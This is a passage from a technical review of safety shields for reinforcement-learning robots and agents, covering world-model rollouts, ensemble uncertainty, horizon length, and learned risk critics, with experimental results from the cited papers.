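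Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates makes this worse. Goodall and Belardinelli do it to avoid overestimating costs and blocking actions needlessly, but a high estimate from one critic is then not enough to block an action, as it would be under the worst-member rule for ensembles.

The acceptance rule in step 6 is much stricter than the operator's stated limit. The operator tolerates a violation probability of Δ = 0.1, and the designers allow for an error of ε = 0.09 in the estimate. The shield accepts an action only if the safe fraction is at least

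$$1-\Delta+\varepsilon = 1-0.1+0.09 = 0.99$$

so at least 507 of the 512 rollouts must be safe. An action with a true risk of 5% is within the operator's limit, but the shield will almost always block it. Goodall and Belardinelli also considered subtracting the margin, which would lower the requirement to 81%. That would avoid most needless blocks, but it could let through actions with a risk well above 10%. They chose the stricter rule.

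### What 512 rollouts can guarantee

The margin is only useful if the estimate really is within 9 percentage points of the truth. Goodall and Belardinelli prove two bounds on how many rollouts this takes. If δ is the probability that the estimate misses by more than ε, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\quad\text{(true dynamics)},\qquad m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\quad\text{(learned model)}$$

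Both come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true mean. With 512 rollouts and ε = 0.09, the first gives a failure probability of about 0.0005 and the second about 0.25. The second is higher because its proof reserves half of the permitted error for mistakes in the model, so the sampling error must stay within 0.045. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples for the same failure probability.

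The paper's settings list a failure probability of 0.01. The bound for the true dynamics supports that figure, but the bound for a learned model would need about 1,300 rollouts to reach it. With 512 rollouts, even a one-sided version, which covers only overly optimistic estimates, gives a failure probability of about 0.13.

The second bound also requires that, at every state, the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state be at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. For 30 steps, the limit is 0.003. If a wheel slips once in 300 commands, a model that never predicts slipping would exceed this limit.

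Even a limit of 0.003 per step seems too loose. Suppose the real robot has a 0.003 chance of falling at each step and the model predicts no chance. The distance at each step is then 0.003, and the robot's risk of falling within 30 steps is 8.6%. That is almost the whole 9-point error, but the proof allots only half of that error to the model. Lowering the limit to 0.0015 would repair the argument.

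Goodall and Belardinelli give a bound on the data needed for such accuracy in environments small enough to count every transition. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares, a distance of 0.003 and 99% confidence, the bound requires about 14 million trials of each action in each square. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound is a sufficient condition. There is no comparable count for games played from images. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a world model with accurate latent predictions also predicts the underlying states accurately. DreamerV3's training encourages accurate latent predictions, but they don't measure how close it gets. The bound doesn't cover the critics' errors.

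### Five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games, training each method once per game for 10 million steps. The table gives the total violations during training. The penalised version of DreamerV3 has no shield, but its policy loses reward for violations. Rainbow is an established algorithm that learns without a world model, and here it had no shield or safety penalty.

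| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with AMBS | DreamerV3 with penalty | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,019 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 108,000 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 67,101 |

The shielded agent had fewer violations than the unshielded DreamerV3 agent in every game. The reduction was 97% in KungFuMaster but only 21% in Enduro, a driving game. Unshielded Rainbow did better than the shielded agent in Enduro, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered more there than the shield. With a single run of each, some of the smaller differences could be luck. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of a fallback policy trained only for safety.

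The agents lost little reward by acting safely. The best score in Seaquest rose from 4,860 to 145,550, and scores in the other games were similar or better. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because avoiding violations also helps to win these games. Still, the best result in the table, 10,936 violations, is about one every 900 steps. That rate is impressive for a video game, which can restart, but far too high for a robot that one fall down the stairs could wreck.

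Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, moved to simulated robot navigation, where the most rewarding route can run through a hazard. Plain AMBS then gave very erratic rewards. They think this happens because the policy proposes the direct route, the shield brakes, and the policy proposes the same route again, so control keeps switching between them. Training the policy to account for safety costs made the results more stable, so the shield evidently works best when the policy rarely proposes unsafe actions.

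Part of the trouble is that AMBS simulates a future in which the shield never intervenes again. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, include the interventions. If the policy could leave the safe region within N steps, their method simulates the policy together with the shield's corrections and updates its estimate of which action will earn the most reward. In grid worlds, short simulations were often enough to find the best safe route. However, their guarantee requires a verified fallback controller and a conservative model of the dynamics, so it doesn't carry over to a robot whose dynamics are unknown.

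### Why one world model is not enough

AMBS draws all 512 rollouts from one world model. They differ because the model's predictions are random and the policy's choices can be too. This variation represents aleatoric uncertainty, but all the rollouts share the model's errors.

In the earlier stairwell example, a shield built on any one of the first four ensemble members would have estimated the risk of a fall at 1% to 3%. Drawing 50,000 rollouts would have made that estimate more precise but would not have revealed the fifth member's estimate of 42%. The two sampling bounds have the same limitation, because more rollouts reduce sampling error but not model error.

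An ensemble is meant to fill this gap. Goodall and Belardinelli describe ensembles as a principled way to quantify uncertainty, although they use a single model. It would be fairly simple for the shield to run AMBS with several world models and compare their safe fractions, but training would take several times as much computation, and the shield would need either more computing time or fewer rollouts from each model. The comparison would help only where the models' predictions of danger differ, and models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

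### How far ahead the shield must look

A better model still won't help if the rollout ends before the violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma work out how long the rollout has to be. They call a state irrecoverable if a violation will follow whatever the agent does, and they assume that the violation always comes within some number of steps H* of entering such a state. A planner with an accurate model can then detect irrecoverable states by looking H* steps ahead, because every action sequence it tries from them leads to a violation.

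In their example, a car approaching a pedestrian needs to look ahead no further than the time it takes to stop. The delivery robot, travelling at 1.5 metres per second, takes about 0.3 seconds to stop on dry carpet and 1.5 seconds on wet tile. At ten commands a second, H* is therefore about 4 on carpet and 16 on tile.

A shield that simulates the policy can sometimes manage with fewer steps. If the policy is driving at the stairs at full speed, its rollouts reach the edge sooner than a braking robot would. Nine steps are then enough to predict the fall while the robot still has the 1.15 metres it needs to stop on wet tile. But a policy that brakes too gently takes longer to reach the edge, and a nine-step rollout could end before the fall. Sixteen steps is the safer choice, provided the designers have accounted for wet tile. They can't just choose 100 steps, because the model's errors accumulate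 with every extra step.

Thomas and colleagues use their rollouts to train a policy and have no shield at run time. They penalize the policy for simulated violations and prove how large the penalty must be to make every unsafe action less attractive than a safe one. The penalty has to grow with H*, because discounting shrinks penalties that come later. In tests on simulated robots that had to run without falling or hitting their heads, a horizon of 10 steps worked slightly better than 5. Their policies earned rewards similar to or better than those of several methods without a world model, with a fraction of the violations.

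They also used an ensemble. Their proof relies on the worst outcome in a set of predictions that contains the true one, but averaging over the models worked better in the experiments, probably because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore, so they used the mean.

The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. With random dynamics, there may be no H*. A robot driving along the edge of the landing might fall at the next step or last for an hour, and a longer horizon always includes more risk. Designers then have to decide how much of that future risk should count against the present action.

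### Learning the probabilities as intervals

Brorholt and colleagues tested this choice directly in 2026. They assume that engineers know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each state is. The agent counts the transitions it experiences and uses the counts to estimate an interval for each transition's probability. The default method starts with a broad interval and moves its ends towards the observed frequency, faster when that frequency falls outside the interval. Another method gives intervals that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, but it needs more data.

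A program called a model checker then calculates the chance of staying safe for h steps, taking all possible paths into account. The pessimistic shield uses the least favourable probabilities that fit the intervals and allows an action if the resulting risk is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. The agent recalculates the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

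This lets the shield represent its lack of data, which AMBS can't do, but a long horizon magnifies the effect of that uncertainty. Suppose the robot has a true 0.03% chance of slipping at each step, or 3% over 100 steps. If the data can only rule out values above 0.1% per step, the pessimistic risk over 100 steps is 9.5%, and the shield blocks an action that is safe enough.

The shield's caution limits the new data the agent collects, so Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random, unshielded action on 5% of its steps. Without these actions, it missed routes with higher rewards in two of the five environments. A robot that receives ten commands a second would get an unchecked random command every two seconds on average, which is acceptable only when the robot is well away from stairs.

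They varied the horizon in all five environments and repeated each experiment 100 times. The horizon made little difference to safety in three of the environments. The other two were "crossroads", where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger comes later, and "gravity", where the agent visits checkpoints near a well that can pull it in.

| Horizon h | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
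|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the crossroads environment, each road is 100 steps long. A shield with a 75-step horizon was no safer than no shield, because the agent had already chosen the dangerous road before the danger came within that horizon. Designers who tested horizons of 6, 25 and 75 steps could reasonably have concluded that the horizon didn't matter. In the gravity environment, each increase in the horizon made the agent safer, but the reward almost disappeared.

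Pessimism didn't always improve safety either. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the final policy with the default shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 7.3% for an agent trained without a shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered data on it. The route then looked safer than the alternatives because its intervals were narrower, so the shield kept the agent on it.

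The gravity environment also shows how much reward is lost when the shield has to learn the probabilities. An agent with no shield earned 30.35 and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that knew the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. With a shield that had to learn them, the agent was about as safe at the default horizon of 100 steps but earned only 8.27. Roughly half of the lost reward therefore comes from shielding itself, and the rest from not knowing the dynamics.

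## The case for treating the models' uncertainty as a danger

The cautious shield of Brorholt and colleagues relied on engineers who could list the states that might follow each action. That list can include a fall even if the robot has never fallen. A world model learned from camera images has no such list. If its training data contain no falls, it won't have learned to predict them, and its rollouts past the top step will show something else.

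The models' predicted futures may well look safe even when the models are wrong. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses the word "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but is "decoupled from reality", and explains that it can arise wherever a model has to go beyond its training data. A shield that only counts unsafe predicted futures can't catch a danger that none of those futures include. Some researchers therefore argue that a shield should treat a transition it can't predict like a known hazard, and keep the robot away from both.

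### The car that jumps out of danger

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, illustrate the problem with a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that steers but moves at constant speed. The car must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The world model learns from images of the car driving, none of which show it entering the rectangle. When the model simulates a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car vanishes and reappears in a safe place.

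A classifier that checks the simulated states for failures finds none, because the car's new position is safe. The error gets worse when engineers train a fallback policy inside the same model. Training favours any action that leads to safe predicted states, including driving into the rectangle, so the policy could learn to avoid hitting the circle by driving through the rectangle. A gap in the data about one hazard can therefore weaken protection against another hazard that the data do cover.

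The predicted car looks normal after its jump, so a test of the predicted state alone will pass it. The test has to check whether the data support the transition, meaning the state and action that led there. Seo and colleagues checked this with 1,000 drives that never entered the failure region. A shield whose detector used only the predicted state recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Giving the same kind of detector both the state and the action raised this to 87%, and a measure of ensemble disagreement raised it to 95%.

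### How UNISafe works

The UNISafe method begins with a world model trained on recordings in which people have labelled the failures. It uses the labels to learn a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the latent state z is safe and negative if it is a failure.

An ensemble of small networks, five for a robot arm and ten for the car, then learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a bell curve. The ensemble is added to a single world model because several full world models would take much more computation to run, and each would keep changing its latent representation during training, leaving the ensemble without a stable target. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

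UNISafe separates disagreement from randomness with the Jensen-Rényi divergence. For K members with predicted distributions f₁ to f_K, it is

$$u=\underbrace{H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right)}_{\text{total uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}},\qquad H(f)=-\log\int f(z)^2\,dz$$

where the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the entropy of all the predictions combined, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. What remains after the subtraction is epistemic. With this choice of H, a computer can calculate u directly from the means and variances, without drawing samples.

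Suppose the delivery robot has an erratic wheel on a familiar floor. All five members predict that it will move 15 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. On the new floor polish, four members predict 15 centimetres and the fifth predicts 25, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 25 square centimetres on the familiar floor and 17 on the polish, so a shield that limited total variance would rate the familiar floor as more dangerous. The Jensen-Rényi divergence is 0 on the familiar floor and 0.39 on the polish.

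However, the score stops rising with distance once the bell curves no longer overlap. If the fifth member predicted a movement of 25 metres, the score would still be 0.39, so it shows that one member in five disagrees but not by how much.

UNISafe then enlarges the set of failures. A transition counts as unfamiliar if u is above a threshold ε, which Seo and colleagues calibrate on held-out recordings. The new margin is

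$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$$

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the transition that led to it was unfamiliar. From this point on, the shield treats driving onto an unpredictable floor as a failure in its own right, just like falling down the stairs.

Avoiding a bad state requires acting before the robot reaches it, so UNISafe learns a safety value function V from the safety Bellman equation:

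$$V(z)=\min\left\{\tilde\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will encounter from there, assuming it takes the safest available actions. Suppose the margin is +1 on familiar floor and −1 on the polish. If the robot is two steps from the polish and moving too fast to stop or turn, every action leads to −1, so its value is already −1, although it is still on familiar floor. If it can still turn away, its value is +1. States with a negative value are past the point of no return. Seo and colleagues learn V and the matching fallback policy by reinforcement learning, entirely inside the world model, with a small discount on the future so that the calculation settles.

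At run time, the world model predicts one step ahead. The shield allows the proposed action if V(z′) is above a small limit δ, and otherwise switches to the fallback policy. If the fallback action is also unfamiliar, an optional rule makes the robot halt and ask for help. Halting suits a robot arm better than a delivery robot moving towards stairs at 1.5 metres per second, which may not stop in time.

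UNISafe does the long look-ahead during training, so it needs no rollouts at run time, whereas approximate model-based shielding runs 512 for every action. But UNISafe's score isn't a probability, so the building manager can't set this shield to a 2% risk of a fall.

### Fewer failures, more unfinished tasks

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of successes and failures. Each row of the table covers 1,000 random starts with the same task policy.

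| Shield | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with "total uncertainty" | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| UNISafe with predicted noise only | 64% | 25% | 11% | 38.7% |

Adding uncertainty to the shield cut failures from 30% to 20%. Success rose by only four percentage points because many of the runs that no longer failed ran out of time instead. The shield also replaced five times as many actions. This is a good trade when failures are as serious as a fall down the stairs, but a doubtful one when the robot would only drop a block.

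The variant based on total uncertainty had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, by a margin small enough to be chance, but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues conclude that a shield should isolate epistemic uncertainty. However, their "total uncertainty" is the variance of the members' average predictions, from networks that assume a fixed amount of noise. In the usual split of variance, differences between those averages are epistemic. Noise can still affect them, since averages are harder to learn from noisy data, but the experiment mainly compares two ways of measuring disagreement. The variant that used only the members' predicted noise is a better test of the principle. It replaced about as many actions as UNISafe did and prevented fewer failures.

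Two standard methods that lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty did even worse, failing in 33% and 41% of runs. The second also replaced more than half of all actions.

A shield that ignores uncertainty can do harm. With a different task policy, which imitates recorded demonstrations, failures rose from 44% with no shield to 51% with the shield that accounted only for recorded failures. A fallback policy that relies on hallucinated escapes would cause such an increase, and Seo and colleagues observed that shield overestimating the safety of unsafe actions and proposing them. UNISafe reduced failures to 15%, but left 28% of the tasks unfinished. In a harder version with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, it cut the same policy's failures from 58% to 31%.

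Penalizing uncertainty while training the task policy did not give the same protection when Seo and colleagues tried it, using the same measure of disagreement as the penalty. The resulting policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%.

The benefit depends on what is missing from the data. In the car example, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 expert drives that avoided the obstacle and added different numbers of random drives, some of which hit it. They measured how accurately each shield classified states as safe or unsafe, giving the two classes equal weight.

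| Random drives added | Known failures only | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

The ordinary shield did no better than guessing when it had no examples of failure, but using the models' uncertainty added nothing once there were 500 random drives to learn from. Disagreement among the models therefore substitutes for examples of failure, and engineers who can safely collect plenty of those examples, perhaps in a simulator, need it less.

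### A real tower

Seo and colleagues ran a hardware test with the game of Jenga, in which a robot arm had to draw a block from a wooden tower and place it on top. The game suits the argument because most ways of toppling a tower never appear in the training data. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure.

The team replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the shield that ignored uncertainty, even though the team had given that shield a stricter limit to make up for its inflated safety scores. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions, and the other shield replaced 8%.

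This gap is much larger than the one in simulation, but the test was also narrower. Every sequence should have been stopped, so the replays don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt good play. A separate trial with a human operator suggests that it allowed careful tilting and pulling, but Seo and colleagues give no figures for that trial. They also kept the arrangement of the blocks fixed, and say the model can't reliably protect a tower built differently, although it can recognise one as unfamiliar and halt.

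They list several other limits. Their calibration covers detecting unfamiliar transitions and doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. The robot has to start in a safe and familiar state. Most importantly, the ensemble can mispredict even a familiar transition, because its members can share an error. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a slippery patch where UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low although the physics had changed.

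Some needless blocks also have a cause that better uncertainty estimates can't remove. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that a world model may compress a safe scene and an unsafe one into the same latent state. A shield that receives only the latent state must treat both scenes alike, so it can't block an action in the unsafe scene without also blocking it in the safe one. They compared three designs on a navigation task, all calibrated to the same rate of missed hazards. The design with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, blocked the fewest safe actions.

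### When the danger is chance

UNISafe deliberately subtracts aleatoric uncertainty, and its Bellman equation doesn't add it back. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore plans for the expected outcome. If the robot's wheel slips once in a hundred turns and all five ensemble members have learned that rate exactly, they agree, and the value function averages the slip with the 99 safe turns.

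Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, address this gap. Their example is a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement can serve the egg or flip it over, depending on how oily the spatula is, which the cameras can't see. Their method, LUCID, trains the shield against an opponent that picks the worst plausible result of each action:

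$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}\,\min_{f\in\mathcal F(z,a)}\mathbb E_{z'\sim f}\left[V(z')\right]\right\}$$

Here 𝓕(z,a) is the set of distributions that the opponent may choose from. Each distribution must be close to the world model's prediction and put almost all its probability on latent states that resemble the training data. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate both limits on held-out recordings.

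The second restriction keeps unfamiliar states out of the worst case, which looks like the reverse of UNISafe's principle. Without it, the opponent's worst case can include disasters that couldn't happen. In a test with a Dubins car whose position drifted at random, the shield classified 2% of safe states as unsafe with the restriction and 76% without it.

A simpler approach is to draw several random outcomes from the model and use the worst. Seo and Bajcsy tried this with ten samples. It worked fairly well for the car, where the drift led to collisions in 3.4% of test drives, compared with 2.1% for LUCID and 21.8% for a shield that planned for the average. It worked badly for a robot arm that had to tip one block so that another slid onto a third, while the simulator varied the sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness. With one of the task policies, the arm failed in 54% of 2,000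 runs without a shield, 50% with the worst of ten samples and 19% with LUCID. Success rose from 44% without a shield to 73% with LUCID. A block can slide in many more ways than a toy car can drift, so ten samples are more likely to miss the bad outcomes.

In replays with the real egg-serving robot on three spatula surfaces, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. But it can't reveal outcomes that the world model never learned to represent, so it complements avoiding unfamiliar transitions rather than replacing it. For the manipulation tasks, Seo and Bajcsy build their shield on UNISafe's training method.

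### Letting the permitted region grow

UNISafe learns from a fixed set of recordings, so a floor that was unfamiliar on the first day stays forbidden until engineers gather more data and retrain the shield. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) makes that retraining part of its method, Dyna-SAuR. The method is meant to prevent failures while the policy is still learning, when exploration is most useful.

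The method starts from the Infoprop rollouts described earlier, which track how much uncertainty comes from the models' lack of knowledge. A state and action belong to the certain safe set 𝒞 if this uncertainty is below a limit and the state is not a failure. The shield tries to keep the robot in states from which it can remain in 𝒞:

$$\mathcal V=\left\{s:\ \text{some policy gives}\ \Pr\left((s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal C\ \text{for all}\ t\le T\mid s_0=s\right)\ge 1-\delta\right\}$$

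A state is in 𝒱 if some way of acting would keep the robot both safe and predictable for T steps with high probability.

Eisele and colleagues train the shield with a reward of 1 for every simulated step inside 𝒞 and a penalty of 100 for leaving, which also ends the rollout. With their discount factor of 0.99, the total is −100 if the robot leaves at once, 0 if it leaves after about 69 steps and 100 if it never leaves. The penalty is the same whether the robot fell or reached a state the models couldn't predict. A rollout that stops where a prediction becomes too uncertain therefore counts as a failure, which settles a difficulty with using Infoprop for shielding. Rollouts that end because small uncertainties have added up over many steps don't incur the penalty.

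Dyna-SAuR changes the action as little as possible, whereas UNISafe switches to a fallback policy. For each state, Dyna-SAuR's shield divides the space of possible actions with a flat boundary and moves any action on the forbidden side to the nearest allowed one. A small extra penalty discourages the shield from forbidding more actions than necessary.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Train seven dynamics models on all the data collected so far.
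2. Train the shield using only simulated rollouts, until those rollouts stop getting longer.
3. Train the control policy with the shield switched on, and let it act in the environment for 40,000 steps.
4. Add the new recordings to the data and start again.

The new recordings include states near the edge of the permitted region. The retrained models can then predict a little beyond the old edge, so the next shield is less strict. This directly addresses the problem He and colleagues encountered, in which a shield hindered its own improvement.

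Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, repeating each ten times. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole while driving to a goal near the end of its track, and fails if it leaves the track or the pole tilts more than about 24 degrees. In Walker, a two-legged robot with a 17-dimensional state and six joints to control fails if its body rises too high, sinks too low or leans too far. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the three methods they compared it with, and on CartPole it never failed more than once in a run.

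Safety reduced reward less than one might expect. Dyna-SAuR earned more reward than the other two safety methods on CartPole and matched the better of them on Walker. The comparison method with no safety mechanism earned the most on both.

The comparison leaves out failures that may have occurred before counting began. Dyna-SAuR needs enough initial data to give the models a region they can predict, and Eisele and colleagues collected these data without safety constraints. CartPole took 30,000 interactions and Walker 4 million. The comparison is fair because they gave the other methods the same data or the same number of unrecorded practice steps, but a real robot would still have to go through this unconstrained stage. At the delivery robot's ten commands a second, 30,000 interactions take 50 minutes and 4 million take more than four and a half days. Half of the actions were random, so the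 robot would have to be far from hazards such as stairs. Recordings from another controller could replace these data if they cover enough different actions.

The method also depends on the models being accurate wherever they are certain. Eisele and colleagues checked this for CartPole by comparing one-step predictions with the true dynamics across two slices of the state space. Every prediction inside the certain region had an error below 0.01. The region of accurate predictions was considerably larger than the certain region, so the shield was also excluding states where the models were accurate. The check was run in a simulator whose physics never changed, and there was no equivalent check for Walker.

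On Walker, the permitted region grew more slowly and the policy's performance levelled off early. A region in 17 dimensions has far more edge to explore than one in four, and the policy visits only a small part of it. Eisele and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards the places where the models have most to learn. Those places lie at the edge of the region that the shield is meant to keep the robot inside, so faster learning would probably mean accepting more risk there.

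## The case for predicting failure directly

The shields described so far all predict how the robot will move, either while it runs or beforehand, to train a fallback policy. But to judge a command near the stairwell, a shield only has to determine whether the robot will fall, and predicting its positions is just a means of doing that. Some researchers therefore train a risk model directly on outcomes. For the delivery robot, engineers would record many drives, mark the ones that ended in a fall, and train a network to estimate the chance of a fall from the current state and the proposed command.

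Such a network makes a single prediction, so errors can't build up from step to step. It is also much faster than approximate model-based shielding, which needs more than 7,000 predictions to check one action with 512 rollouts of 15 steps.

Predicting failure directly requires recordings of falls, and the network's predictions hold only for policies like the recorded ones. Suppose the robot is on dry carpet, 30 centimetres from the top step and heading for it at 1.5 metres per second. The recorded policy always braked hard and stopped within 23 centimetres, so the network learns that this position is safe. A new policy that brakes gently and needs 50 centimetres to stop would go over the edge, but the training data would contain no fall from that position. Engineers with a dynamics model could simulate the new policy instead.

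### Fear, collisions and recovery

An early risk model of this kind was meant to stop agents from forgetting the catastrophes they had learned to avoid. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), which focused on deep Q-learning. In deep Q-learning, a network learns to predict the future reward of each action from a store of recent experience. Once an agent gets good at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the store. The network then forgets that the catastrophe is bad, and the agent starts causing it again.

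Their remedy keeps the last k states before every catastrophe in a separate, permanent store. A "fear model" learns to tell these danger states from safe ones, and so to score the chance of a catastrophe within k steps. Training then subtracts the score F, multiplied by a constant λ, from the value that the Q-network learns to predict:

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The fear model therefore changes what the policy learns but never blocks an action. It would also need adjusting before it could serve as a shield, because half of its training examples are danger states. If only one state in 1,000 is really a danger state, a well-trained fear model would give a state with a 1% risk a score of about 91%.

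The value of k matters for the same reason a rollout's horizon does. Lipton and colleagues found that when k was too small, the score rose only in states where catastrophe was already inevitable, and the method did not seem to help.

Later models took the planned actions into account. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) describes a network that estimates the chance of a collision from the robot's state, its observations and a planned sequence of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) extends this to moving pedestrians with an ensemble of five networks. Each network uses the pedestrian's recent movements to predict the chance of a collision for 11 candidate manoeuvres. Each is trained on a different bootstrap sample and makes 20 predictions per manoeuvre with a random part of the network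 switched off (dropout). All 100 predictions take 32 milliseconds on a modest processor.

The controller picks the manoeuvre with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}=200\,\operatorname{Var}(p)+25\,\operatorname{mean}(p)+2\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

where p is the predicted chance of a collision and t_goal is the estimated time to reach the goal. These weights make the controller very wary of disagreement. In the earlier stairwell example, the five members' estimates had a mean of 10% and a variance of 0.0256. The risk itself would add 2.5 to the cost, and the disagreement would add 5.1.

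In simulation, Lütjens and colleagues added noise to the observations or hid the pedestrian's position or velocity. The variance of the networks' predictions at least doubled each time, and the robot had fewer collisions than one that ignored the variance. But when they replaced the cooperative pedestrians of the training data with uncooperative ones, the variance did not rise significantly. Perhaps the observations still resembled the training data, since cooperative pedestrians also walk straight ahead while they are far away, or perhaps dropout underestimates uncertainty. Either way, the networks had learned the risk of walking near people who make room, and their variance did not clearly indicate that the new pedestrians would fail to do so.

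Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, turned a risk model into a full shield. Its safety critic learns

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

where c is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 if it isn't. An episode ends at its first violation, so with γ = 1 the critic estimates the probability that a violation ever happens. With a smaller γ, it mixes how likely the violation is with how soon it comes. At γ = 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen in 20 steps scores 12%, the same as a 12% chance of falling right now. A designer who reads the score as a plain probability would set the threshold too high.

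If the score of a proposed action exceeds the threshold, a recovery policy takes over. Thananjeyan and colleagues train this policy to minimise the score. The critic learns from the behaviour of the combined system, so its estimate accounts for future rescues, unlike the estimate in approximate model-based shielding. The task policy learns from each rescue as though its own proposal had produced the result. Otherwise it would not link the unsafe proposal to the outcome and might keep proposing the same action.

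The critic can still accumulate error because it learns the risk of each state from its own estimate for the next state. During training, a mistake near the stairs can spread backwards to states further away. Even so, Recovery RL performed well when Thananjeyan and colleagues compared it with five other methods on six simulated tasks. It traded off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method, and three times more efficiently on a physical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images.

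Before any of this training, the critic learns from recordings of violations, which people can stage under supervision. The recordings need to show only how the task can go wrong, not how to do it well. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* collects failures in varied practice environments, such as simulators, where they do no harm. It uses them to train a model of both the dynamics and the catastrophic states, then plans actions that avoid danger in the real setting. For the delivery robot, engineers could tape the outline of the stairwell on a flat floor and count every crossing as a fall.

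### When the fatal action comes early

Failures during training help only if what the agent learns from them generalizes to new environments. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019) tested this with agents that could learn about danger in a limited number of layouts and then had one attempt at each new layout.

The first experiments used a grid of 25 squares containing one goal and one square of lava. Standard agents trained on 1,000 layouts still walked into lava on new ones, even when they were perfect on the training layouts. Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained agents reduced these catastrophes. So did a blocking classifier, a network trained on recorded states and actions to predict whether the next step would end in lava. The blocker rejected an action if the predicted risk was too high, tried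 the agent's next choice, and ended the episode if no action passed. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with the blocker reached the goal less often than agents without it, possibly because it raised too many false alarms.

The second test used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Ensembles of five agents, which either voted or averaged their preferences, fell into lava about as often as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference. In the grid, the agent hits the lava one step after the bad action, whereas in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in mid-air. They didn't try the blocking classifier in CoinRun, and it would have suited the game poorly because it recognises only the action immediately before the harm.

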